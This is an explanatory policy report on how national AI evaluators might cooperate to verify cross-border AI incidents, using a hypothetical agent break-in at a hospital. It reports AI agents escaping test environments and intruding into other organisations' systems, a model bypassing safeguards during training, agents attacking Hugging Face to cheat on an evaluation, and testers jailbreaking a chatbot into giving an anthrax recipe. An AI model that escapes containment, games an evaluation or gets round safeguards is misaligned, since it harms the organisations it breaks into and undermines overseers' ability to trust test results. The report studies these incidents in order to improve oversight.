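# Channels between national AI evaluators: joint testing, shared standards and verification during incidents

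## National AI evaluators and what verifying a claim involves

A national evaluator is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that tests advanced AI models. These are the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision). The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from around the AI safety summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Many people still call these bodies AI safety institutes, although the first two have dropped "safety" from their names. Companies build almost all of the models, so a government without its own testers has to rely on what developers choose to tell it.

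Ten of these evaluators now belong to an international network, and some of them have tested the same model side by side. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and got into other organisations' computers, in one case a foreign government's. When an incident like this crosses a border, officials on both sides need to know quickly what is true. Contacts between evaluators might now help with this too, through joint testing beforehand and a permanent line between their technical staff. Whether they would depends largely on what these bodies can do and on what it takes to check a claim about an AI model.

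### What the testers do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded of the evaluators. A New York Times profile of it, carried by The Indian Express, describes how four experts asked a chatbot for help making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Testers call this elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and tuning to bring out what a model can do rather than what it does when first asked. When the team finds a weakness, it tells the company, which tries to fix it and reports back.

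Other tests measure skill. In one AISI test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much faster. The institute also studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, because a model that behaves well only during tests would make most other results unreliable.

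### Money, powers and access

AISI is well funded but lacks legal power. At the time of the portrait it had roughly 100 staff and £360 million of government backing, and Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, plus £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Developers do not tell AISI how they train their leading models, and it sees new models before release only under voluntary agreements, which The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes. The White House interrupted that access in September 2026, and testing resumed in October. British ministers have since promised to look at rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada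 Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it published its best-known evaluations under its previous name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. It too works by agreement with AI companies. It has had relationships with OpenAI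 and Anthropic since the Biden administration, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the addition of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, though it kept testing internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. An executive order on AI security prompted the halt. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Publication did not stop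 entirely. The center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so testers needed no permission. By November the center had no permanent leader, and the Associated Press reported that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. A foreign evaluator that calls CAISI during an emergency may therefore reach people who do not have the most important results or cannot share them.

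Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent. *Article 92* (European Commission) allows this when the documents a company has supplied are insufficient, or to investigate a Union-wide risk. The Commission can demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to its source code. The office must first consult a board of member states, and each demand must state its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Fines for breaking the AI Act's rules on such models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

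The AI Office has few staff to use these powers. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports a parliamentary answer in which the Commission counted more than 140 people in the office and over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can help. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it could evaluate a model next if the answers fall short.

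Singapore's AI Safety Institute is an example of an evaluator in a smaller country. It is a partnership between the government's media and technology regulator and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. A $50 million grant that began in October 2022 funds all the centre's work on trustworthy technology, including AI testing. According to the institute's *About Us*, its testers concentrate on whether models behave safely in languages other than English and on how agents behave, for example whether they leak data during routine tasks. They did much of this work jointly with Japanese, Korean and Canadian counterparts. Such an institute contributes testing methods and language skills to a shared investigation, but is less likely to provide early access to an unreleased American model.

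China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 and is a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not test models itself, although several of its member institutions did. Its exact relationship to the Chinese government is unclear. The association is not part of the network that the other four belong to, so any channel to Beijing has to be outside that network.

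### The Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Britain, France, the European Union as a bloc, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. It grew out of a statement that ten countries and the EU signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not individual members of the Network, while Kenya joined without having signed. The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the members adopted the present name and Britain became coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

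The new name fits what the Network produces. In February 2026 it published a list of points on which its members agree. They agree that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, give the uncertainty of their results and check the transcripts of test runs for errors. The fullest version of the list is the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A longer guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul later that year. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says it covers choosing objectives, comparability between evaluations, elicitation and keeping logs. Members have also run joint tests, in which evaluators from several countries test the same model and compare methods and results.

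This work covers how to test a model well but includes no procedure for an emergency. The members also want somewhat different things from their cooperation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in December of building trust in AI. Two months later, NIST's announcement *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gave the aims of US participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. Members can cooperate on measurement methods despite this difference, but a joint public finding that an American company's model broke into a foreign hospital would put more strain on their cooperation.

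### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an AI agent running on a company's servers in country A gets into the patient-records system of a hospital in country B. The hospital's technicians see that something has copied files and created a new administrator account. B's government has to decide whether somebody attacked it.

The imagined case is plausible. An OpenAI model bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The intrusion happened in June 2026 and became public in September. Both the imagined case and the real one are AI incidents, meaning discrete events in which an AI system malfunctions, is misused, is compromised or acts unexpectedly, and causes or threatens serious harm.

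Notification, verification and attribution are different activities that follow an incident, and they are easy to confuse. Notification means telling another government that an incident has happened or is suspected. Verification means using checkable evidence to establish whether a claim about a model or an incident is true. Attribution means judging who is responsible and whether they acted deliberately.

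In the hospital case, notification might be a call from A on a Thursday to report that a model under test escaped on Tuesday and may have reached B's health network. B has not yet checked any of this. Companies also send notifications. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Slides from an American workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a one-way message, typically from industry to an authority within a fixed period, and incident response as real-time work that involves communication in several directions. They warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The same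 caution applies between governments, since a prompt notice may be wrong in its details, but a government that waits until it is sure may notify too late to help.

Attribution is harder because several different scenarios could leave the same traces in the hospital's logs. The agent may have escaped from a company's test. A criminal may have rented it. A's intelligence service may have sent it, or a contractor of the hospital may have given an ordinary agent far too many permissions. These scenarios differ mostly in what instructions the agent received and who gave them. Except in the contractor's case, the records of this are probably in A or with the attacker. Evaluators can supply some of this evidence. Police, intelligence services and ministers will supply the rest and make the judgement.

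People who accept every entry in an incident's logs can still disagree about who is to blame. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable has objected to calling the agents in the 2026 incidents "rogue" because, in his view, the word deflects blame from the people who ran them.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

"Verify what happened" is too vague an instruction for a technical team, because the hospital incident raises at least four separate claims and evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

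The first claim to verify is that the model was capable of breaking into a system like the hospital's. The evidence comes from test runs on the exact version of the model, with a record of the elicitation and of the tools the agent had. A single genuine success shows that the model can do it, but repeated failures may only show that the testers did not try hard enough, as the anthrax chatbot's first refusal illustrates. Someone also has to read the transcripts to check that a success was genuine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 did so to cheat on an evaluation, and a score obtained that way is weak evidence of the skill the evaluation was meant to measure.

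Evidence that the event happened has to come from the hospital's access logs, network traffic records, the altered files and backups from before the break-in, because model testing can't show that anyone broke into the hospital's systems. All of this evidence is in B, and it can be lost over time because systems overwrite old logs and an intruder with administrator rights can delete them. To verify this claim, B needs its own computer-security responders more than it needs an AI evaluator.

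The third claim, that this model caused this event, connects the other two. Matching records are one kind of evidence for it. If the company's transcripts show an agent issuing certain commands and the hospital's logs show the same commands arriving at the same times, the case is strong. The model's version matters a great deal because companies update models often, and a test of this week's version may not be evidence of what last month's version did. The version can also be surprisingly hard to identify. A combination of OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude got into third-party systems in other incidents. In several of the 2026 cases, an Israeli testing firm, Irregular, was evaluating the agents for the developer, so three parties could hold the records.

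The other method is reproduction, in which testers build a copy of the hospital's system, run the same model in it with the same tools and instructions, and see whether it takes the same route. Evaluators are best trained for this part of the work, but it provides weaker evidence than it appears to. A successful reproduction shows that the model could have done it, but the same may be true of a rival's model. Nor does a failed attempt rule the model out, because its behaviour varies from run to run. Reproduction is most useful when the records have a gap or one side does not trust the other's records.

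The last claim to verify is that a fix works. The company may say that it has retrained the model or strengthened the test environment, or that a supplier has patched the flaw the agent used to get out. Testers check this by running the reproduction again with the fix in place, many times and with variations, because a patch can close one route and leave the model just as likely to try another. One escape is enough to show that the fix has failed, but containment in every run only puts an upper limit on the escape rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that limit is about 3 divided by the number of independent runs, so after 100 runs without an escape the true rate could still be around 3 per cent, which would be too high for a model that runs millions of times a day.

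### From first report to shared finding

The technical staff of two governments have to complete roughly six steps to reach a finding that both governments accept. In the hospital case, the steps would be as follows.

1. Notify. Someone in A tells someone in B, or the reverse, and both sides order the preservation of logs and of the exact model version. It helps if the caller knows whom to call. A standing channel is a permanent line between named technical contacts, with agreed procedures, which they use routinely as well as in emergencies.

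2. Get access. B's evaluator needs the model, or else needs A's evaluator to test on its behalf. If the model is open-weight, B can download it. If it is a company's unreleased research model, B depends on a voluntary agreement, on the goodwill of A's government or, if B is in the EU, on a formal demand with a deadline. Access also runs the other way, since A's testers cannot rebuild the break-in without details of the hospital's system, and these may be confidential.

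3. Set up the test. The two teams agree which of the four claims they are testing, then build the copy of the hospital's network and fix the tools, the prompts, the number of attempts and the definition of success. Small choices at this point can change the answer.

4. Run it, repeatedly, and keep full transcripts.

5. Reconcile the results. If A's team reproduces the break-in in 2 runs out of 50 and B's in 20, they have to find out whether the model differs, or the set-up, or only the scoring. Laboratories in other fields prepare for this with proficiency tests, in which they all analyse identical samples and somebody compares their answers. Without such a history, neither team knows how much disagreement to expect when nothing is wrong.

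6. Clear the finding for release. Lawyers, the company, the hospital and the security services may all have a say in what goes to the other government and what goes to the public. In the United States a cyber assessment might come out of the new classified process, and B would then be waiting on officials who took no part in the test.

AISI's test of Mythos, the model Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, is the closest guide to how fast verification can go. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. But it tested only capability, the developer was willing, and it had no second government with which to reconcile results. The hospital's investigators would also have to rebuild a damaged system and match records held in two countries, while ministers in B waited to hear whether to treat the break-in as an attack.

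## Four views on whether evaluator channels would help

The wait in the hospital case would be shorter if the two teams of testers already knew each other and had agreed how to work together. Some writers therefore want governments to build on the network of allied evaluators they already have. Others would start with one narrow channel between Washington and Beijing, because a mistaken accusation between those two could do the most damage. Sceptics expect governments to ignore or close such channels during an incident, when they would be valuable. Several hundred scientists think voluntary commitments are too weak and want an international body to which companies must report.

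### Build on the allied Network

*Safer together* starts from the fact that companies deploy the same AI systems in many countries, so a breach in one place can cause failures in others. Writers from The Future Society, a non-profit, published it on the OECD's AI policy site shortly before the Network's first meeting. They proposed that the Network agree protocols for sharing data, evaluating models jointly and communicating in an emergency, and they expected these to allow a rapid international response. Joint tests, staff exchanges and workshops would build up shared knowledge beforehand.

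The next premise is that the evaluators are similar enough to do this. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reviewed the future members' public statements and listed nine things an evaluator might do. Most members planned to do the same seven, including research, testing and publishing guidance, and only the EU's office would also act as a regulator. But they had not agreed on what counts as a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, or on the steps in a test. CSIS advised them to take on a few projects, meet perhaps every six months, and exchange researchers, which it thought fairly cheap. Most importantly, it advised them to agree on the meaning of terms such as red teaming, which is attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the hospital case, shared terms would save the two teams time when they set up their test and later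 when they worked out why one had reproduced the break-in ten times as often as the other.

How much evaluators can tell each other is a harder question. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) sorted information by the risk of sharing it. They saw little risk in sharing testing software, views on which models to test and for what, or definitions of an AI incident. They expected evaluators to hold back details of a model's architecture and their better elicitation techniques, since others could use both to build more powerful systems.

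Test results fall in between. Sharing them would inform evaluators who have no access to the model. But companies might then be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements, and results on cyberattacks involve national security. Adan and colleagues suggested sharing the methods for national-security tests only among countries that already share intelligence. For the rest, they wanted secure protocols like those financial intelligence units use to exchange information about money laundering.

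The plan has a weakness. The material that is easy to share helps two teams prepare, but after an incident they need the exact model version, the elicitation record and the transcripts, which evaluators are much more likely to want to withhold. Even after years of exchanging software and definitions, the teams might not have settled whether A's testers may send B's testers a transcript that shows how an agent escaped.

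The last premise is that methods and contacts developed in calm periods will help in an emergency. All three papers date from late 2024, before the Network had met, so this was only a prediction. Later work supports part of it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND, describes exercises in which participants played through an imagined AI crisis. The players needed international cooperation to manage models and risks that crossed borders, but their negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. RAND recommended multilateral arrangements that governments can activate quickly.

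*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by examining what a government would need in different AI crises. In its pilot, coordination came out as a "no-regret" capability, one worth having whichever crisis occurs. The paper recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking in advance the state of a government's "trust networks" with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps would add little to budgets. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident reporting and cross-border exercises among the weaker areas of current readiness.

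These findings are good evidence that improvising is slow, but weaker evidence for joint testing in particular, because a list of phone numbers and a legal agreement signed in advance might save as much time as several years of testing models together.

*Safer together* also warns that under its own proposal, if evaluators specialise and rely on each other's results, a diplomatic quarrel could leave one of them without a skill it needs. In the hospital case, if B has no access to the model and accepts A's test instead, it is trusting an arm of the government whose company may be at fault.

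### Start with a line between Washington and Beijing

If the agent got into a nuclear command network instead of a hospital, leaders in Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The affected country might be unable to tell whether the system had acted by accident or on orders. The Network could not connect the two governments in such a crisis, however well its members worked together, because China is not a member.

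Elmgren and Koh, who also work at IAPS, make the fullest case for a dedicated line in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They find existing links between the two governments inadequate in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. The defence telephone link, for example, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. The people on these lines could report an incident, but they lack the specialist knowledge to judge how serious it was. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.

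Elmgren and Koh would limit the new line to technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. A line between the United States and China would be easier to coordinate than one among ten countries, and the two lead in advanced AI. Regular exchanges in quiet periods would keep the line working. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with CAISI, an evaluator, supplying the expertise. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, describes a similar arrangement in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, in which dedicated technical staff might work from existing AI safety institutions.

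Elmgren and Koh consider the line one of the least demanding tools available to either government, because it would be voluntary, carry only communication, and commit neither side to anything enforceable. They take seriously the objection that China might demand concessions in return for joining, as it has done before. They answer that neither side can use the line as leverage if both expect to gain about equally from it.

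They see some signs of this. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to advanced AI. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi Jinping has spoken of "technological loss of control". There is interest in cooperation in China too. Writing from Tsinghua University, Xiao (2026) argued in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

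Supporters also want to start before a serious incident occurs. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren conclude from earlier arrangements, such as the two countries' talks on military safety at sea, that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides get something useful from them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, say the two governments need "a habit of talking".

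The scenario in which governments have only minutes to respond is a good argument for a telephone line but not for model testing, since even AISI's findings on Mythos took six days. In those minutes, one government can use the line to send a warning or a denial, and the other has to decide whether to believe it. Evaluators become useful over the following days, while both governments decide whether to accept the explanation. Their earlier contacts may affect how far each side believes the other's technical account.

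The limits that Elmgren and Koh set also pose a difficulty. They would keep attribution off the line and handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other mechanisms. But at the time of the first call, nobody may know whether the act was hostile. Their wording leaves ambiguous cases within the line's scope, and the technical staff could perhaps exchange times, commands and model versions without discussing blame. But each side will know that blame will depend on these facts.

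Supporters of a hotline also disagree about who should run it. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because they think military contacts are especially likely to suffer when relations worsen. Governments can also report only the incidents they know about. Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Elmgren and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start anyway because it may take too long to mature.

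### Doubts that the lines will hold or matter

Few people hold the whole of the sceptical view. Its premises come from several writers, some of whom support talks with China.

The most familiar doubt about these channels is that governments stop answering. Elmgren and Koh themselves note that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Cooperation between allies can also break down, as when Washington interrupted Britain's early access to American models in September 2026. The timing of these failures matters more to the sceptic's case than their number, because an AI incident that resembles an attack is itself a reason for two governments to quarrel. A line between them is therefore most likely to fail in the situations they built it for, and a good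 record in quiet years would be weak evidence that it will work in a crisis.

Another doubt is that a channel could give rivals sensitive information. A useful notice of an escape has to describe what the model did, which reveals something about its abilities and the flaw that let it out. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful through tense periods, but that its durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The problem is worse for verification. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London institute Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or training processes.

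*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, supports talks and lists crisis channels among the things that would not constrain American AI development. But it warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits, which other countries could use to catch up with or overtake the United States. It notes that the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships in the 1920s, and the Biological Weapons Convention also began as talks.

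Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argues that the AI race complicates any talks on cooperation because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to VOA, McGuire thinks the modest results of the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. On this view, the two governments could probably agree to notify each other, but verification would require much more, because one side would have to let the other test a model or examine its records.

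A channel might also stay open and still make little difference. In the RAND exercises, governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share, and two governments that depend on the same company learn nothing new by calling each other. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that the recent security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. If so, better engineering might prevent more harm than better diplomacy. But LeCun is disputing the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, and when an engineering failure affects a hospital in another country, both governments still need to know what happened.

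These doubts are better reasons to expect a line to fail than to avoid building one. A line that fails half the time is still better than none, unless having it does some harm. It could leak technical details, lead to the drift that R Street fears, or give false reassurance, since a government that had ordered an attack could use the line to call it an accident. The case against building a line depends on these harms, which will vary a good deal with what information the line carries.

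### An international body with a duty to report

On 13 October 2026 more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published an open letter about AI models capable of cyberattacks. The letter followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The signatories warn that without immediate changes, such incidents will continue and do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

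The signatories blame weak containment for much of this. Their letter, quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they consider voluntary commitments by companies insufficient to correct this, and that six companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures a month earlier, with no formal means of enforcement.

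dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives the wording of the recommendations. Organisations that develop, test or deploy such models should start by air-gapping them, which means isolating them from outside networks. An air gap also rules out much useful work, so governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models access to the internet. The same body would "record and track containment failures". Reporting to it would be compulsory, and the reports would eventually become public, so that researchers could learn from them and others could hold companies to account.

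Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, one of the signatories, compares this to aviation, where the whole industry learns from the study of each accident. He adds in Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting a single regulatory system.

In the hospital case, the company would have to report the escape whether or not governments A and B were on good terms. This partly answers the sceptics, because B would no longer depend entirely on the company's openness or the political mood in A. The events of 2026 give the idea mixed support. Much of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies' own disclosures, so not everything stayed secret under the existing arrangements. But the public learned of the Australian break-in only after three months, far too long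 for a government trying to work out whether it is under attack.

A registry would not verify the reports in it. The signatories propose a body that sets standards and keeps records, but somebody would still have to obtain the model, rebuild the hospital's system and check whether the company's account was true. The body would need its own testers or have to borrow them from national evaluators. Publication would probably come too late to help during an emergency, although it would let outsiders correct a mistaken finding afterwards.

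The larger obstacle is authority, because the letter cannot bind any company and governments would have to create the body and impose the duty to report. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* notes that the Trump administration opposes binding regulation that could hinder innovation and has promoted a voluntary code instead. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days before the letter that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient for dealing with rogue systems. The four companies whose disclosures prompted the letter are all American, so a body without American participation would have no authority over the developers most relevant to its work.

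Leading AI scientists, including Bengio, had earlier called for a more gradual approach in a statement covered by Fortune (2024). They wanted national authorities to cooperate first and an international body to follow.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that better-designed summits will not produce binding global rules under present conditions. The United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry through a treaty, private investment far exceeds what governments can spend on oversight, and allies as well as rivals disagree about basic facts. The researchers note that crises have broken such deadlocks before. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led to nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tension had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attack of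 2017 led to stronger national cyber authorities. A crisis makes inaction harder to justify and weakens those who would otherwise veto a response, but only until attention moves on.

They do not recommend waiting for one. In their case studies, governments did best when they could use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring systems. They therefore want governments to give AI safety institutes formal roles in crisis response, fund them accordingly, and prepare treaty texts and private channels between officials and between experts. Chatham House also emphasizes that personal contacts and recurring meetings within existing technical networks help build trust in a crisis.

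The argument partly supports each of the four views. It supports the sceptics' view of what governments will sign today, and it implies that the binding body the scientists want is unlikely in the near future. But it also suggests a plan for the scientists, who could write the containment standards and the registry's rules now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a disaster. For people who want to build on the Network, it is a reason to give the evaluators emergency duties before an emergency happens.

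It is less clear how the thesis applies to the US–China line. The Washington–Moscow hotline supports the thesis, since the superpowers set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow their communications were. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet ambassador had to give telegrams to a messenger and hope he would not stop to chat on the way. The article concludes that governments should not wait for a similar scare over AI.

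In September 2026, six months after the Chatham House paper came out, the United States and China agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The agreement followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents but nothing on the scale of Chernobyl, which suggests that governments may not need a disaster that large before they cooperate. This is consistent with the argument of Wilkinson and colleagues, who allow that limited coordination is possible in narrow areas, and a narrow channel may need a smaller shock than a treaty does.

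The case studies are less helpful on speed, because Wilkinson and colleagues ask why some crises led to lasting rules, not how quickly governments established the facts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reads their three main cases (the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19) as examples of networks that people built during the crisis rather than before it. A sceptic could conclude that people will find the contacts they need once a crisis begins, while the paper treats the cases as a reason to prepare. Neither reading shows how much time earlier contact would have saved.

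### Where the views fit together

These views are largely compatible, and the same people sometimes support more than one. IAPS has published the proposals for both the Network and a US–China line, and Oliver Guest, who co-wrote the paper on the Network, has since joined AISI. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme at Canada's AI Safety Institute, signed the scientists' letter, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has talked with counterparts in the G7, a group of large democracies, about a "technology stability board" to evaluate models.

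The proposals would also play different roles in the same incident. If A and B were allies, their evaluators could repeat each other's tests. If they were the United States and China, a limited channel could carry the first notice and basic technical facts. Requiring companies to report incidents would give both governments information to pass on, and a registry would keep a record of the incident for others to study. All of these arrangements need an agreed definition of an AI incident. Adan and colleagues put such definitions among the safest things to share, and Elmgren and Koh want a common classification and a standard form for notices. This work could therefore begin before the larger disagreements are settled.

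The plans conflict over secrecy. The scientists want containment failures to become public eventually, but China and the United States are unlikely to report candidly over a line between them if they expect their reports to appear in a public registry. Delaying publication would reduce this problem but not remove it. Companies might also become more guarded with evaluators they admit voluntarily if the findings could end up in the registry.

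Supporters and critics of US–China talks also disagree about what success would look like. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" into real technical and political cooperation. That progression is close to the drift R Street warns against. A channel that stays narrow might satisfy R Street, but it would carry notices and give the other side little it could check.

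Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. CAISI has a small budget and would take part in the Network, a channel with China, and probably any international body as well. Time its testers spent on one would leave less for the others.

### Five questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much secrecy a government should tolerate to keep a rival talking, but most of it is about five questions of fact.

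1. Do evaluators in different countries get the same results from the same model? The case for the Network assumes that they do, or at least that they know how much difference to expect. If two teams disagree and cannot find out why, a second test gives ministers another argument instead of a check.

2. Can evaluators disclose enough for somebody else to check their findings? Transcripts and elicitation methods are the best evidence, and they are also what companies protect and rivals would like to have. If evaluators can share only conclusions, the other government has to take them on trust.

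3. Do evaluators get access to the right model in time? Agreed methods are of little use to a team that is still negotiating for the model a month after the incident. The scientists' case for compulsion is stronger if voluntary access tends to fail during disputes, and weaker if companies and governments usually restore it within days.

4. Does earlier practice make a real response faster? No government has yet handled a large AI emergency with a partner it had trained with, so the evidence has to come from other fields. Pandemics and computer security offer the closest comparisons, because specialists there had worked together across borders before the emergencies began.

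5. Do the lines survive political conflict? Godek and Elmgren think regular meetings and a narrow scope can keep a dialogue going between rivals, while the sceptics point to the calls that nobody answered. The question applies to allies too, and for them the test is whether technical staff can go on exchanging results while their governments are in dispute.

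## Whether evaluators in different countries get the same results

The Network has published three joint tests, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and South Korea and Singapore have since run another on their own. All four used models that are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tests are more useful as evidence about method, because they show how much competent teams' results can differ on the same model and what the teams had to do to find out why.

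### A maths test in three countries

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean evaluators each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their technical staff met every week. One test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems already too easy to distinguish good models from one another. The teams used it anyway to study the testing process, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

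All three teams put eight worked examples before each question and asked the model to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. But the Singaporean team measured a score of 89.9 per cent, against the American team's 96.4 per cent. The teams then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the parser, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text, which can mark a right answer wrong if it searches in the wrong place. The other was the limit on how many tokens (fragments of words) the model could write, which can cut the model off before it reaches an answer if set too low. With both problems fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, a change of about 83 questions.

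The corrected scores still differ slightly. Britain got 94.8 ± 0.6 and the United States 96.4 ± 0.5, where the ± figures match one standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score. The standard error for a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), which for Britain is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the scores is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the 1.6-point gap is about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20, so the two set-ups probably still differed in some way.

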